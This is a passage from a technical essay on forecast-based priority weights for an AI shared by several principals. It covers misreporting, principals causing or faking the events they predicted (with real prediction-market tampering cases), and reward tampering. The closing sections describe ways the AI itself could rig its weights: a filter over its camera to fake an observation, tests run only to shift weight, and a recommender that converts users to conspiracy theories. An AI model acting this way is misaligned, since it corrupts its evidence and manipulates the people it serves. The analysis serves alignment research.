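A forecaster with no stake would maximise the same sum if their probabilities were proportional to P_s × v_s. Under a strictly proper score that forecaster would report those probabilities, so Lowland does too. For rain, it reports

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%

With the quadratic score, the lie lowers Lowland's expected score from 0.76 to 0.7375. Lowland accepts the lower score because the lie gives it more weight on wet days and less on dry ones. It would also report 75% under other strictly proper scores.

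The distortion can be much larger for rare disasters. A principal who believes a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening, and who would value influence 20 times as much during one, reports a chance of about 17%.

If Highland also believes 60% but has no stake, it reports 60%, and the AI settles a bet between two regions that agree about the weather. This bet works like insurance and may suit both. Misreporting does more harm when both regions flood easily. Both then report 75%, so no weight moves, but the mixture forecast is also 75%, which neither region believes. If the AI used that figure to decide how much water to release from a reservoir, it would be relying on the wrong probability.

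Wanting rain doesn't cause this problem on its own. If a wet day is worth an extra 100 to Lowland however much weight Lowland has, the 100 raises Lowland's expected benefit by the same amount whatever forecast it reports.

### Two Alices with the same preferences

The AI could try to correct Lowland's forecast by finding out how much Lowland values influence in each state. But it can't learn this from Lowland's choices, however many it observes. In the cake example, the original Alice, who doesn't care about the cake's colour, would make the same choices as an Alice who thinks the colours are equally likely but enjoys red cake nine times as much as green.

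| | Original Alice | Alice who prefers red cake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of red | 90% | 50% |
| Value of a whole cake, red or green | 30 or 30 | 54 or 6 |
| Value of half a cake, red or green | 20 or 20 | 36 or 4 |
| Expects from the colour bet | 27 | 27 |
| Expects from an even split | 20 | 20 |

The two women also expect the same from each of the robot's other seven plans, so they would make the same choices among all nine. In general, a belief P with utility U leads to the same choices as a different belief P′ with utility U × P/P′, because

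P × U = P′ × (U × P/P′)

The only restriction is that P′ can't be zero where P is positive.

Critch and Russell's formula for the AI also uses beliefs and utilities only as a product. They define each principal's utility over the whole sequence of states, which includes the colour of the cake, so their theorem covers both Alices. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the original Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and the other Alice's only to 0.83. But the second Alice values the red cake more, so the robot gives it to her too.

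This makes it impossible to identify a lie from preferences alone. The original Alice gained by claiming that red was only 50% likely. Her false report produces the same ranking of plans as the honest report of a woman who is 90% sure of red but values green cake nine times as much. A robot that overruled Alice because of her ranking would also have to overrule the honest woman.

If the robot only had to serve Alice, it could ignore the difference. But it needs her actual belief to plan with her forecast, to pass that forecast on to Bob, or to judge whether the cake bet is a good idea. If Alice and Bob both think the colours are equally likely, but she loves red cake and he loves green, the bet is a sensible trade that raises what each expects from 20 to 27. It passes the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed, because both would want the bet under a single shared belief. The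 original bet fails that test, yet the robot observes the same preferences in both cases.

### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is the standard account of how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices. It gets a unique answer by assuming *state-independent utility*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state. Under this assumption, a whole cake is worth the same to Alice whatever its colour, so the robot must conclude that she is 90% sure of red.

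In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a problem with Savage's method of inferring people's beliefs from their bets, and Savage accepted that it was serious. In Aumann's example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation. He would rather win money if she survives than if she dies, because he would enjoy it little without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would therefore overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

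The AI can't test the assumption by checking whether a principal ranks outcomes in the same order in every state. The Alice who loves red cake passes this check, since she prefers a whole cake to half a cake in either colour. Karni (1996) argues in *Probabilities and Beliefs* that state-independent utility is a tacit convention that Savage's axioms don't imply, so the probabilities inferred from someone's choices need not be their beliefs.

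The truthful voting rules that Bahel studied use the same convention, since each voter reports a single value for each outcome. For example, the friends vote on whether to go to the beach if it's cloudy or if it's sunny, with the park as the alternative. One of them thinks clouds are 60% likely and sun 40%, but her preference for the beach over the park is twice as strong in the sun. She votes for the beach in the sun, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6. Her vote serves her interests, but it doesn't show which weather she expects.

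The convention is probably good enough for a household robot, but it is much less reasonable for governments that share a powerful AI, since they would surely value control over it more in a war than in peacetime. An AI that assumed otherwise would mistake their fear of war for a belief that war was likely.

Economists disagree about whether better experiments can solve the problem. Karni and Zvi Safra argued that they can't in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). Karni then proposed a design that recovers beliefs but requires arbitrarily large payments, in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999). An AI that rewards people with priority weight can't meet that requirement, because no weight can exceed 1.

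A newer method asks about something else. Tsakas (2026), in *Belief Identification by Proxy*, adds a second uncertain event, the *proxy*, in which the person has no further stake once the original state is known. For Lowland, the proxy could be whether a barometer reads low the evening before. Suppose the AI asks how likely a low reading is if rain follows, and scores the answer only on days when it rains. Influence is worth twice as much on all of those days, so the doubling cancels and Lowland answers honestly, say 70%. In the same way, it puts the chance of a low reading before a dry day at 20%. If both sides also accept from past records that the barometer reads low half the time, Lowland's probability of rain, p, must satisfy

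0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p = 60%. The AI has recovered the belief without asking about it directly. But Lowland may work out what the barometer questions are for, and if the AI will use the recovered belief to set its weight, it again has a reason to lie. The method also needs a proxy whose overall probability is known, which may be hard to find for something like the collapse of a treaty.

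For events that happen often, the AI can compare forecasts with results. If it rains on only 60% of the days for which Lowland reports 75%, the AI can adjust for the difference without knowing whether Lowland is lying or mistaken. The events in which principals have the largest stakes, such as wars and pandemics, are usually too rare for this method.

### Paying experts for decisions they dislike

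A principal can also have a stake in what the AI will do with a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) describes a company whose strategy chief asks a division head how likely demand for a new product is to be high. The chief will fund the product if the probability is high enough, and funding it would make the division head more powerful.

Suppose the chief funds the product if the forecast is 50% or above and rewards the forecast with a quadratic score, and funding is worth 0.1 to the division head on the same scale. If the division head believes 40%, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.76. Reporting 50% lowers the expected score to 0.75 but gets the product funded, for a total of 0.85. The division head gains by falsely reporting 50% whenever their true belief is between about 18% and 50%.

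Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*:

payment = proper score − expert's own utility from the decision taken

The deduction in this payment cancels the expert's utility from the decision and leaves only the proper score, so honesty is best again. In the example, the chief deducts 0.1 whenever the product gets funded, so reporting 50% is worth 0.75 and reporting the truth is worth 0.76. Boutilier proved that every truthful payment rule in this setting has this form. The expert's utility may depend on both the decision and the outcome. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the chief will decide, as long as the chief promises to deduct the expert's value for whatever decision follows.

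But the chief has to know the expert's utility. If the chief deducts 0.09 instead of 0.1, anyone who believes between 40% and 50% will still report 50%. If the chief knows each of the expert's utilities to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the chief always estimates in the same way, for example by taking the lowest plausible value. With a quadratic score, the second bound limits the misreport to √δ, so an error of 0.01 can shift a forecast by up to ten percentage points. The damage is usually smaller, because a misreport matters only if it changes the decision, and small misreports do so only near the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good for the company. Boutilier suggests using a score that penalizes errors more heavily near the thresholds that matter most.

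Experts may also refuse to take part. For example, an expert might stay silent if they think the company will fund the product anyway. To guarantee that no expert does better by staying silent, the company may have to pay an expert as much as the difference in value to them between their most and least preferred decisions. Boutilier concludes that the method suits experts whose interests are close to the company's, or whose stakes are small. The principals of a shared AI may have large and opposed stakes, and because weights sum to one, the AI can compensate one principal only by taking weight from another.

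The AI could make a similar correction for Lowland. If it knew that weight was worth twice as much to Lowland in the rain, it could halve Lowland's score on wet days before comparing it with Highland's. Lowland would then report 60%. But suppose both regions start with a weight of 0.5 and both forecast 60%. On a wet day Lowland's adjusted score is 0.42 and Highland's is 0.84, so Lowland's weight falls to 0.395. On a dry day their scores are equal and their weights stay the same. Lowland would lose influence every time it rained, even though the two regions made the same forecast. A fixed bonus on wet days could cancel this loss for one shared forecast, but not for all of them.

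### Risk aversion and outside bets

Lowland's stake may be financial. Suppose rain would destroy half its wealth, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and each unit of weight is worth a small fixed sum of money. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to Lowland if it rains, so Lowland again reports 75%. If rain would double its wealth instead, Lowland would report about 43%.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), which reprints a 1988 analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler, compares scoring rules with two other ways to elicit a probability. The lottery method asks what chance of winning a prize the person finds as attractive as winning the same prize if the event occurs. The other method asks the person to price a note that pays a fixed sum if the event occurs. If the person's utility is linear in money, all three recover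 the person's belief. If it isn't, the lottery method works only when the person has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler called the *no-stakes condition*. Scoring rules and notes can mislead even without such a stake, unless the payments are close to zero. Control by lottery therefore removes the effects of risk aversion but not those of a stake.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested these effects on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. The students bet on rolls of two ten-sided dice, so the researchers could calculate the probabilities the students should have reported. With an ordinary quadratic score, reports were too close to 50%, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people. Some students also received a bonus if the event occurred, and they reported significantly lower probabilities. A risk-averse person values extra money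 less when they already receive the bonus, and by lowering their report they can earn more from the score if the event doesn't occur, in exchange for earning less if it does.

Raising the payments tenfold, to a top prize slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary, made the reports less accurate. Hypothetical payments gave less biased but noisier answers. The biases were mostly in the direction the theory predicted, but not always of the predicted size. These results are good evidence that stakes distort reports even when everyone could in principle know the correct probability, and they suggest that larger rewards won't fix the problem.

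An outside bet can lead people with very different beliefs to report the same forecast. Armantier and Treich considered a person who is paid by a proper score and can also bet some money on the event elsewhere. Raising a forecast slightly from R works like buying a small bet on the event at a price of R per dollar won, because the score pays more if the event occurs and less if it doesn't. If the outside bet costs 50 cents per dollar won, a risk-averse person who bets some but not all of their money there will report 50%, because at any other report they could get the same protection for less money by shifting between the two bets. With the utility function Armantier and Treich use as an illustration, if people have half the maximum score available to bet, everyone whose belief is between 50% and about 83% reports 50%.

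In the experiment, students who bet more on an event tended to give more biased forecasts of it. Kadane and Winkler had found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market in equilibrium. If all the principals were risk-averse, could trade freely in the same market and valued weight like money, they would all report the market price. The score-based update would then leave their weights unchanged, and the AI would learn only what it could have read from the market.

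The AI may not know its principals' outside holdings. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offers two ways to deal with hidden holdings. The first assumes that utility has an upper limit, so a large enough prize makes a person's other holdings unimportant. The cap on weights limits how large a prize the AI can offer, which is also a problem for Karni's design. The second infers the holdings from choices the person makes before giving any forecasts. A government that knew the purpose of those choices could choose misleadingly, or change its investments afterwards.

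## Principals who bring about what they predicted

The rules that reward honest forecasts assume that forecasters cannot affect the event. A region that forecasts rain can do little to make it rain, but a government that forecasts the collapse of a treaty can walk out of it. *Steering* means acting to change which event occurs, or what the AI observes, in order to shift the weights. If an act raises the chance of an event by d, its value to the principal is

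d × (benefit if the event occurs − benefit if it does not)

and the principal gains by doing it whenever this is more than it costs.

### How much weight depends on the event

Suppose Alice and Bob again have equal weights and forecasts of 90% and 10%. Under the Bayesian weight update, Alice ends up with a weight of 0.9 if the event happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.8. Under the score-based update with a quadratic score, she ends up with 0.7 or 0.3, a difference of 0.4. An act that makes the event ten percentage points more likely raises her expected weight by 0.08 under the Bayesian update and 0.04 under the score-based one.

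In general, let a principal with weight w report R while a rival with the remaining weight reports Q, and let M be the mixture forecast. The amounts that depend on the event are

score-based: 2w(1 − w)(R − Q)

Bayesian: w(1 − w)(R − Q) / (M(1 − M))

Since M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, the Bayesian amount is at least twice the other. The table shows both amounts for principals with equal weights.

| Forecasts | Bayesian update | Score-based update |
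|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1% and 0.01% | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Identical | 0 | 0 |

A principal gains the most priority from steering outcomes where principals disagree most, and gains none where they agree. The fourth row is the rare disaster that the quadratic score handled badly, but here that weakness protects against steering. For causing the disaster, the Bayesian update would give the first principal nearly half of all the priority, the logarithmic score with a floor would give them about 0.08, and the quadratic score would give them almost nothing. The trade-off is awkward because an update that lets the AI learn a lot from a rare event also gives a lot of priority to whoever causes it.

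No other strictly proper score removes the motive to bring about what one predicted. Under any such score, a person who thinks an event is more likely gets the best expected score by reporting a higher probability. A higher report therefore scores more than a lower one if the event occurs, and less if it does not. So whenever two principals give different forecasts, the outcome shifts weight from one to the other. An AI can prevent this only by ignoring their forecasts.

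In the cake example, the proper score doesn't reduce Bob's motive to change the cake's colour. Under either update, whoever is right about the colour gets the whole cake, so food colouring that turns a red cake green is worth 30 to Bob.

Because the weights sum to one, Bob's stake in the outcome is always equal and opposite to Alice's. If the event is a flood, the principal who called it unlikely has a reason to strengthen the river banks, which is useful. But starting a fire usually takes less effort than preventing every fire, so the motives to cause and to prevent an event probably won't cancel out.

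### Calling an event and then causing it

Honest principals who are already confident gain little by steering the outcome. If Alice truly believes that the event is 90% likely, making it certain adds only ten percentage points to its probability. She can gain much more by bringing about an event that nobody expects.

Suppose Alice and Bob both think an event has a 10% chance if left alone, but Alice can bring it about. If she reports 10% and does nothing, her weight stays at 0.5. If she reports 100% and then causes the event, her weight rises to 0.70 under the score-based update and 0.91 under the Bayesian one.

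Her report misleads Bob about what would have happened without her. But once she has decided to act, she believes the 100% she reports, so a truthful rule cannot stop her and only gives her a reason to forecast her own plan accurately.

Alice could instead report 0% and prevent the event, but she would gain only 0.0025 under the score-based update because Bob nearly agrees with her. With the quadratic score, her gain is proportional to the square of the gap between Bob's forecast and the outcome she brings about. A principal who can choose freely therefore gains most by doing whatever the others least expect, which is a worrying incentive to give a government.

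People already bet on events that one person controls, using *prediction markets*, which sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, took bets on which words people would say during the October 2025 earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the size of the market at $84,000. The bets on those words paid out at once, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*, and Armstrong described the episode as spontaneous fun. The sums were small, but an executive who had bet on those words could have read them out just as easily to win.

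### Changing what the AI observes

In Critch and Russell's formula, the weights change with what the AI observes, so a principal can influence them by changing the observation without changing the event itself. A red light bulb in the kitchen might work as well as food colouring.

The formula treats the AI's own actions as given, so principals gain weight for predicting what an action will lead to, but not for predicting which action the AI will take. The principals' own actions, however, count as part of the world they are trying to predict. If a principal plans to tamper with a thermometer and forecasts the false reading, they gain weight for an accurate forecast.

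Tampering can backfire when the AI also uses the falsified reading to make plans. A region that fakes a flood warning to confirm its forecast may gain weight, but the AI will then manage the reservoirs as if a flood were coming. Tampering is least risky for a principal when the reading affects only the weights.

Somebody appears to have falsified a temperature reading in Paris that decided bets on Polymarket. The bets were on the city's daily temperature, as measured by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 and 15 April 2026 the readings jumped, and bets on an outcome with an estimated chance of about 1% paid off. The winnings totaled $34,000, including $21,000 for one trader, according to Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*. Météo-France, the national weather service, found physical signs of interference and complained to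 the police. NPR (2026) reported that a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and that people on online forums suspected a lighter or a hairdryer. The sensor has since been moved, but Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

Polymarket settled bets on the war in Ukraine using a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* describes how, in November 2025, the map briefly showed a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. The advance vanished from the map after the bet paid out. Users had staked $1.3 million on the question, according to Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the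 Situation in Myrnohrad*, and some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%. The institute disavowed the edit and removed the employee involved, but Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* notes that the institute otherwise stayed quiet. It now puts a notice on the map while its staff are editing it.

Bettors also pressure people who report events. In March 2026 the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian described, in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, how bettors threatened to kill him unless he rewrote a report of an Iranian missile impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least one bettor offered him a share of the profits, and that millions of dollars may have depended on his post. Fabian considered changing the report, but left it as it was and went to the police.

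In Paris and Washington, brief access to one instrument or one file was enough. The principals of a powerful AI would have more to gain than these bettors, and some would have intelligence services.

### Rewards that never rise with harm

The most dangerous bets are on events that cause harm. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reported experts' warnings that betting on wildfires could lead to disaster. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, noted that a market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They worked out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for making things worse for the organiser.

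For a single harmful event, such as an attack, it is easy to build a scoring rule under which no report earns more if the event occurs. The rule adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score if there is no attack. Someone who reports a 1% chance of an attack then gets 1.9999 if there is none and 0.0199 if there is one, while someone who reports 100% gets 1 either way. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report.

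Shi and colleagues also proved that, with n forecasters, an organiser who uses a rule with this protection must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as under a rule without it. The comparison requires both rules to give forecasters a strong enough reason to think about their answers. In a correction to the paper, they define a rule as providing incentive c if no fixed answer guarantees a forecaster an expected payment within c of the best available.

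The factor of n arises because the forecasters can't fund each other's payments the way bettors in a pool do. If nobody may gain from an attack, nobody's payment can rise when one happens. If honest forecasters must also never expect to lose money, the organiser has to pay at least c to each forecaster who is sure there will be no attack, even if all n of them give the same answer.

Priority weights create a worse problem because they sum to one, so if the disaster lowers one principal's weight, it must raise someone else's. Some principal gains weight from the disaster under any update that depends on whether it happened.

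The AI could avoid this by reserving some weight for an outside cause, such as a charity. Suppose it sets each principal's weight to a quarter of their payment under the rule above. Two principals who forecast a 1% and a 0.01% chance of disaster then have almost 0.5 each if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, their combined weight is about 0.005, and the AI works almost entirely for the charity. The principals lose control of the AI just when they need it most, even though they may have done nothing wrong. A milder version would take less weight from them, but would also give them less reason to forecast carefully.

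Such rules also require agreement about which outcome is harmful. Shi and colleagues extended their analysis to cases where the organiser's utility is uncertain and found a similar overpayment.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reached a related conclusion about a company that asks an expert which project to choose. If the company scores the expert only on how accurately they forecast the result, the expert may prefer a project that is certain to fail over a better but uncertain one, because failure is easier to predict. They proved that the rules that prevent this amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, with nobody allowed to bet against it. But under these rules the company can reward the expert only for honestly stating the project's expected value, not the probability of any particular result. Shares work because everyone who holds them wants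 the same project to succeed, whereas principals who share an AI may want it to do different things.

### Making the bets smaller

A designer could limit how far any one event moves a weight, but a hard cap gives people a reason to misreport again. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Bob reports 10%. The score-based update can change a weight by at most 0.1. If Alice honestly reports 90%, her weight rises by 0.1 if the event occurs and falls by 0.1 if it doesn't. If she reports 36% instead, her weight still rises by 0.1 if the event occurs, but falls by only 0.03 if it doesn't.

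Shrinking every change by the same factor η, as some learning algorithms do, avoids this. With η = 0.1, only 0.04 of the priority depends on the event instead of 0.4, so steering is no longer worthwhile if the trouble it takes outweighs 0.04 of the priority for Alice. But the expected gain from honest bets also shrinks to a tenth. The designer has to hope that steering is troublesome enough for a small reduction in the bets to deter it.

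Small steps also give little protection against persistent tampering. Suppose Alice forecasts 90% and Bob 10% every day, and Alice rigs a sensor so that the AI always observes the event. Even with η = 0.01, her weight climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 275 days, unless Bob changes his forecasts or somebody checks the sensor.

### Events nobody controls

Another remedy is to adjust weights only after events that no principal can influence. A list of such events has to take into account how the AI will measure them, because a principal who can't influence an event, such as the weather, might still falsify its measurement. In August 2026 Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify the outcomes of some of its weather markets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes these as markets on something that people have very little control over, but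 the bettors in Paris could profit from a false thermometer reading without controlling the weather.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows how much it can matter how an outcome is measured. It examines a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Polymarket originally used the price at a single instant, so someone who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price past its starting level.

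After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders in the final ten seconds on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even just before the close, which is when late orders have the best chance of changing the result. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the traders had no new information about Bitcoin. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when unusually large late orders went against it, compared with 1% of the time in normal windows.

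Dai and colleagues attributed $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts, and found that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. In August, Polymarket began using an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the result only a sixth as far, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. In the affected windows, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million over the 79 days before the change and $8,000 over the 79 days after it. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose those accounts by their earlier profits. The change in the orders is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on who made money.

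Averages and independent sensors could make an AI's observations harder to corrupt too. But they don't help with events that a principal can cause, and excluding those events from the list would leave out most wars, treaties and economic policies. An AI most needs to know whose forecasts to trust on these matters, and a principal who forecasts rain well may be very bad at forecasting wars. An AI that never adjusts weights after such events also prevents its principals from making the bets on them that they would have wanted.

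### Penalties for interference

The AI could instead punish principals it catches causing events they predicted. Suppose a principal can predict and then cause an event that everyone else puts at 10%, and anyone caught loses all their weight. The table shows how likely detection must be before a principal who cares about expected weight prefers to do nothing.

| Starting weight | Update | Weight if not caught | Detection needed |
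|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Score-based | 0.70 | More than 29% |
| 0.5 | Bayesian | 0.91 | More than 45% |
| 0.1 | Score-based | 0.17 | More than 42% |
| 0.1 | Bayesian | 0.53 | More than 81% |

Principals with little weight are the hardest to deter, because the AI can't take more weight from them than they have. A stronger penalty would have to come from outside the weighting system, for example through a fine or a treaty.

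Experience with the stock market gives some reason for optimism. In the online discussion *Small Game Fallacies*, one commenter cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that the stock market also gives people a motive to bomb a company's offices, yet this very rarely happens. Another points out that investigators can trace large stock-market gains. A shared AI has few principals, all of them identified, so everyone can see whose weight rose. But a large gain from an unlikely event doesn't prove interference, because an honest forecaster who saw the event coming would gain just as much.

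*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model with audits in which an expert's forecast can change the probability of the event. In this model, strictly proper scoring rules failed to deter manipulation, but a simple class of other scoring rules succeeded. This gives some hope of deterring manipulation through forecasts, but secretly sabotaging a sensor is a different kind of interference and may be much harder to detect.

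Penalties also give principals a reason to plant evidence against each other, because any weight the AI takes from one goes to the others. For example, Alice could warm the thermometer herself and leave Bob's hairdryer beside it.

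## When the AI itself gains from shifting the weights

The robot can reach the cake more easily than Alice or Bob can. It could add food colouring itself, hold a filter over its camera or avoid looking at all. Whether it has a reason to do any of this depends on whose beliefs it plans with. Under Critch and Russell's formula, it plans with its principals' beliefs. An engineer might instead give it the weights and let it plan with its own beliefs, which may well be more accurate. This change gives the robot a reason to favour some principals over others.

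### Planning with the mixture forecast

Suppose the AI takes action a and then observes o. Principal j has weight w_j and gave o the probability P_j(o given a), and the mixture forecast for o is M(o given a). The Bayesian weight update changes the principal's weight to w_j × P_j(o given a) / M(o given a). An AI that treats the mixture forecast as its own belief can average this new weight over everything it might observe:

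Σ M(o given a) × w_j × P_j(o given a) / M(o given a) = w_j × Σ P_j(o given a) = w_j

The mixture forecast cancels, and principal j's probabilities add up to one, so the AI expects every principal's weight to stay the same on average, whatever action it takes. The same argument applies to each later step, so this is true however far ahead the AI plans.

For example, suppose two principals each have a weight of 0.5. If the AI takes action a, principal 1 gives some event a probability of 90% and principal 2 gives it 50%, so the mixture forecast is 70%. Principal 1's weight rises to 0.643 if the event occurs and falls to 0.167 if it doesn't. Under the mixture forecast, principal 1's expected weight is therefore 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.5, the same as before.

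Constant expected weights do not quite rule out manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess-playing agent whose side depends on a coin toss. Normally it gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. White's victory is its goal half the time either way, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A shared AI might similarly try to give weight to each principal just when that principal is easy to please.

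An AI that plans with the mixture forecast gains nothing from this either. As in the theorem's proof, its expected score for any plan is the sum of what each principal expects under their own beliefs, multiplied by that principal's current weight. A plan can score higher only if at least one principal expects to do better under it. The frozen-lake agent planned this way. Desai and colleagues computed its policy over a set of 331 possible beliefs, so its plan accounted for how each move would affect the weights.

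The food colouring is useless to the robot if Alice and Bob both know that it turns any cake green. Both then give green a probability of 100% once the robot has used the colouring, so their weights stay equal, the robot splits the cake and each of them gets 20. If the robot instead looks at the cake without colouring it, each expects 27.

### Paying to settle a disagreement

The AI gains from finding out which principal is right. In the cake example, the robot's best available score is 20 when the weights are nearly equal and rises towards 30 as either person's weight approaches 1. An observation that makes the weights less equal can therefore raise the expected score, and never lowers it.

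If the robot can't see the cake, the weights stay equal and it scores 20. Once it has seen the colour, one person has a weight of 0.9 and the score is 27. The robot would therefore let each person lose up to 7 units of utility so that it could see a colour that neither cares about. In a dark kitchen, it might accept that loss to get a lamp. When Alice and Bob are equally confident in opposite colours, the lamp raises the score only if their confidence is above two-thirds, and by at most 10.

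Alice and Bob would both approve of the lamp. But by any single estimate of the chance of red, the bet lowers their average from 20 to 15, and a lamp that takes 7 from each of them lowers it further, to 8. The AI would use resources on bets that leave its principals worse off on average. It would also look for the questions that divide them most, even if the answers had no other use. In the cake example, it prefers that one person end up with nearly all the weight, but it doesn't matter to the AI which one.

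In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) found a similar motive in AI systems that learn a user's goals from data the user provides. Under their assumptions, such a system has a reason to make the data more informative but no reason to distort it. They warn that the system might forcefully interrogate the user. An AI that serves two governments might likewise want to test a weapon because the governments disagree about whether it works. It would count harm to each government according to that government's weight, and harm to anyone else only if one of the governments cared about it.

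### Planning with its own beliefs

Now suppose the AI knows that *a* makes the event certain, and suppose it tries to maximise the weighted sum using whatever weights the principals have later. It will later be able to give principal 1 a utility of 10 and principal 2 a utility of 6 at the same time.

| | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets | Principal 1's weight | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
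| AI does nothing | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| AI does a at no cost | 10 | 6 | 0.643 | 8.57 |
| AI does a at a cost of 0.5 to each | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0.643 | 8.07 |

Doing a raises the AI's score by 0.57, although neither principal gets anything more. The gain is the shift in weight, 0.143, times the gap of 4 between the two utilities. In the last row, both principals lose for certain, and the AI still prefers that to doing nothing. If the AI could repeat a, and the principals made the same forecasts each time, principal 1's weight would reach 0.95 after five repetitions and the AI's gain would be 1.80. An AI that planned with the mixture forecast would expect exactly 8 from doing a when a takes no utility from either principal, so it would have no reason to do it.

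The direction of this motive also depends on where the zero point of each utility function is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every number in principal 2's utility function doesn't change that principal's preferences, but it turns the 6 into a 16, and the AI would then prefer to shift weight to principal 2. An AI that plans with the mixture forecast would behave as before, because it expects principal 2's weight to be the same on average whatever it does, so the extra 10 units add the same amount to the value of every option. A designer could choose the numbers so that both principals' best outcomes counted equally, but would have to choose them again whenever the AI's options changed.

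The AI can gain in this way only from actions whose results the principals disagree about. It gains nothing from using dye if both understand its effect, but a camera filter that neither has considered could work. Suppose neither Alice's nor Bob's prior allows for a filter, so each forecasts the same colour with or without one. The robot can put a red filter over its camera, "observe" a red cake, raise Alice's weight to 0.9 and give her the whole cake. Its score rises from 20 to 27, even though it knows the observation is no evidence of the cake's colour.

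### Goals that an agent can influence

Armstrong and colleagues studied agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. They call the learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it learns. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts the agent can discover but not alter.

The paper's main example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is more easily rewarding for the child than medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, the child will get the same answer from either, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child follows the same procedure in both cases, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ.

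The Bayesian weight update has the same property. It is uninfluenceable for an AI that believes the mixture forecast, because the weights are that AI's beliefs about a coin that has already landed, but it is riggable for an AI that knows more than its principals about what its actions will do. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any riggable process can lead an agent to accept a sure loss by every goal it might end up with, if its possible goals are suitably relabelled. The last row of the table above shows such a loss.

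They also trained simple agents on a small grid that contained the two parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her anyway and scored 9.5, while an agent that acted directly on what she would say scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went for the money. Judged by the answer they would have given, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. Similarly, a shared AI that plans with its own beliefs could run a test whose result it already knows in order to move the weights, or refuse to run one that would favour a principal who is hard to please.

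*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems that can change what a person wants. In one example, a user dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a system recommends scores −100, but it converts the user, who then values each further one at 100. A system that scores each recommendation by the user's preferences at the time will convert the user if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper proves that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence a person's preferences if doing so raises its long-run average score.

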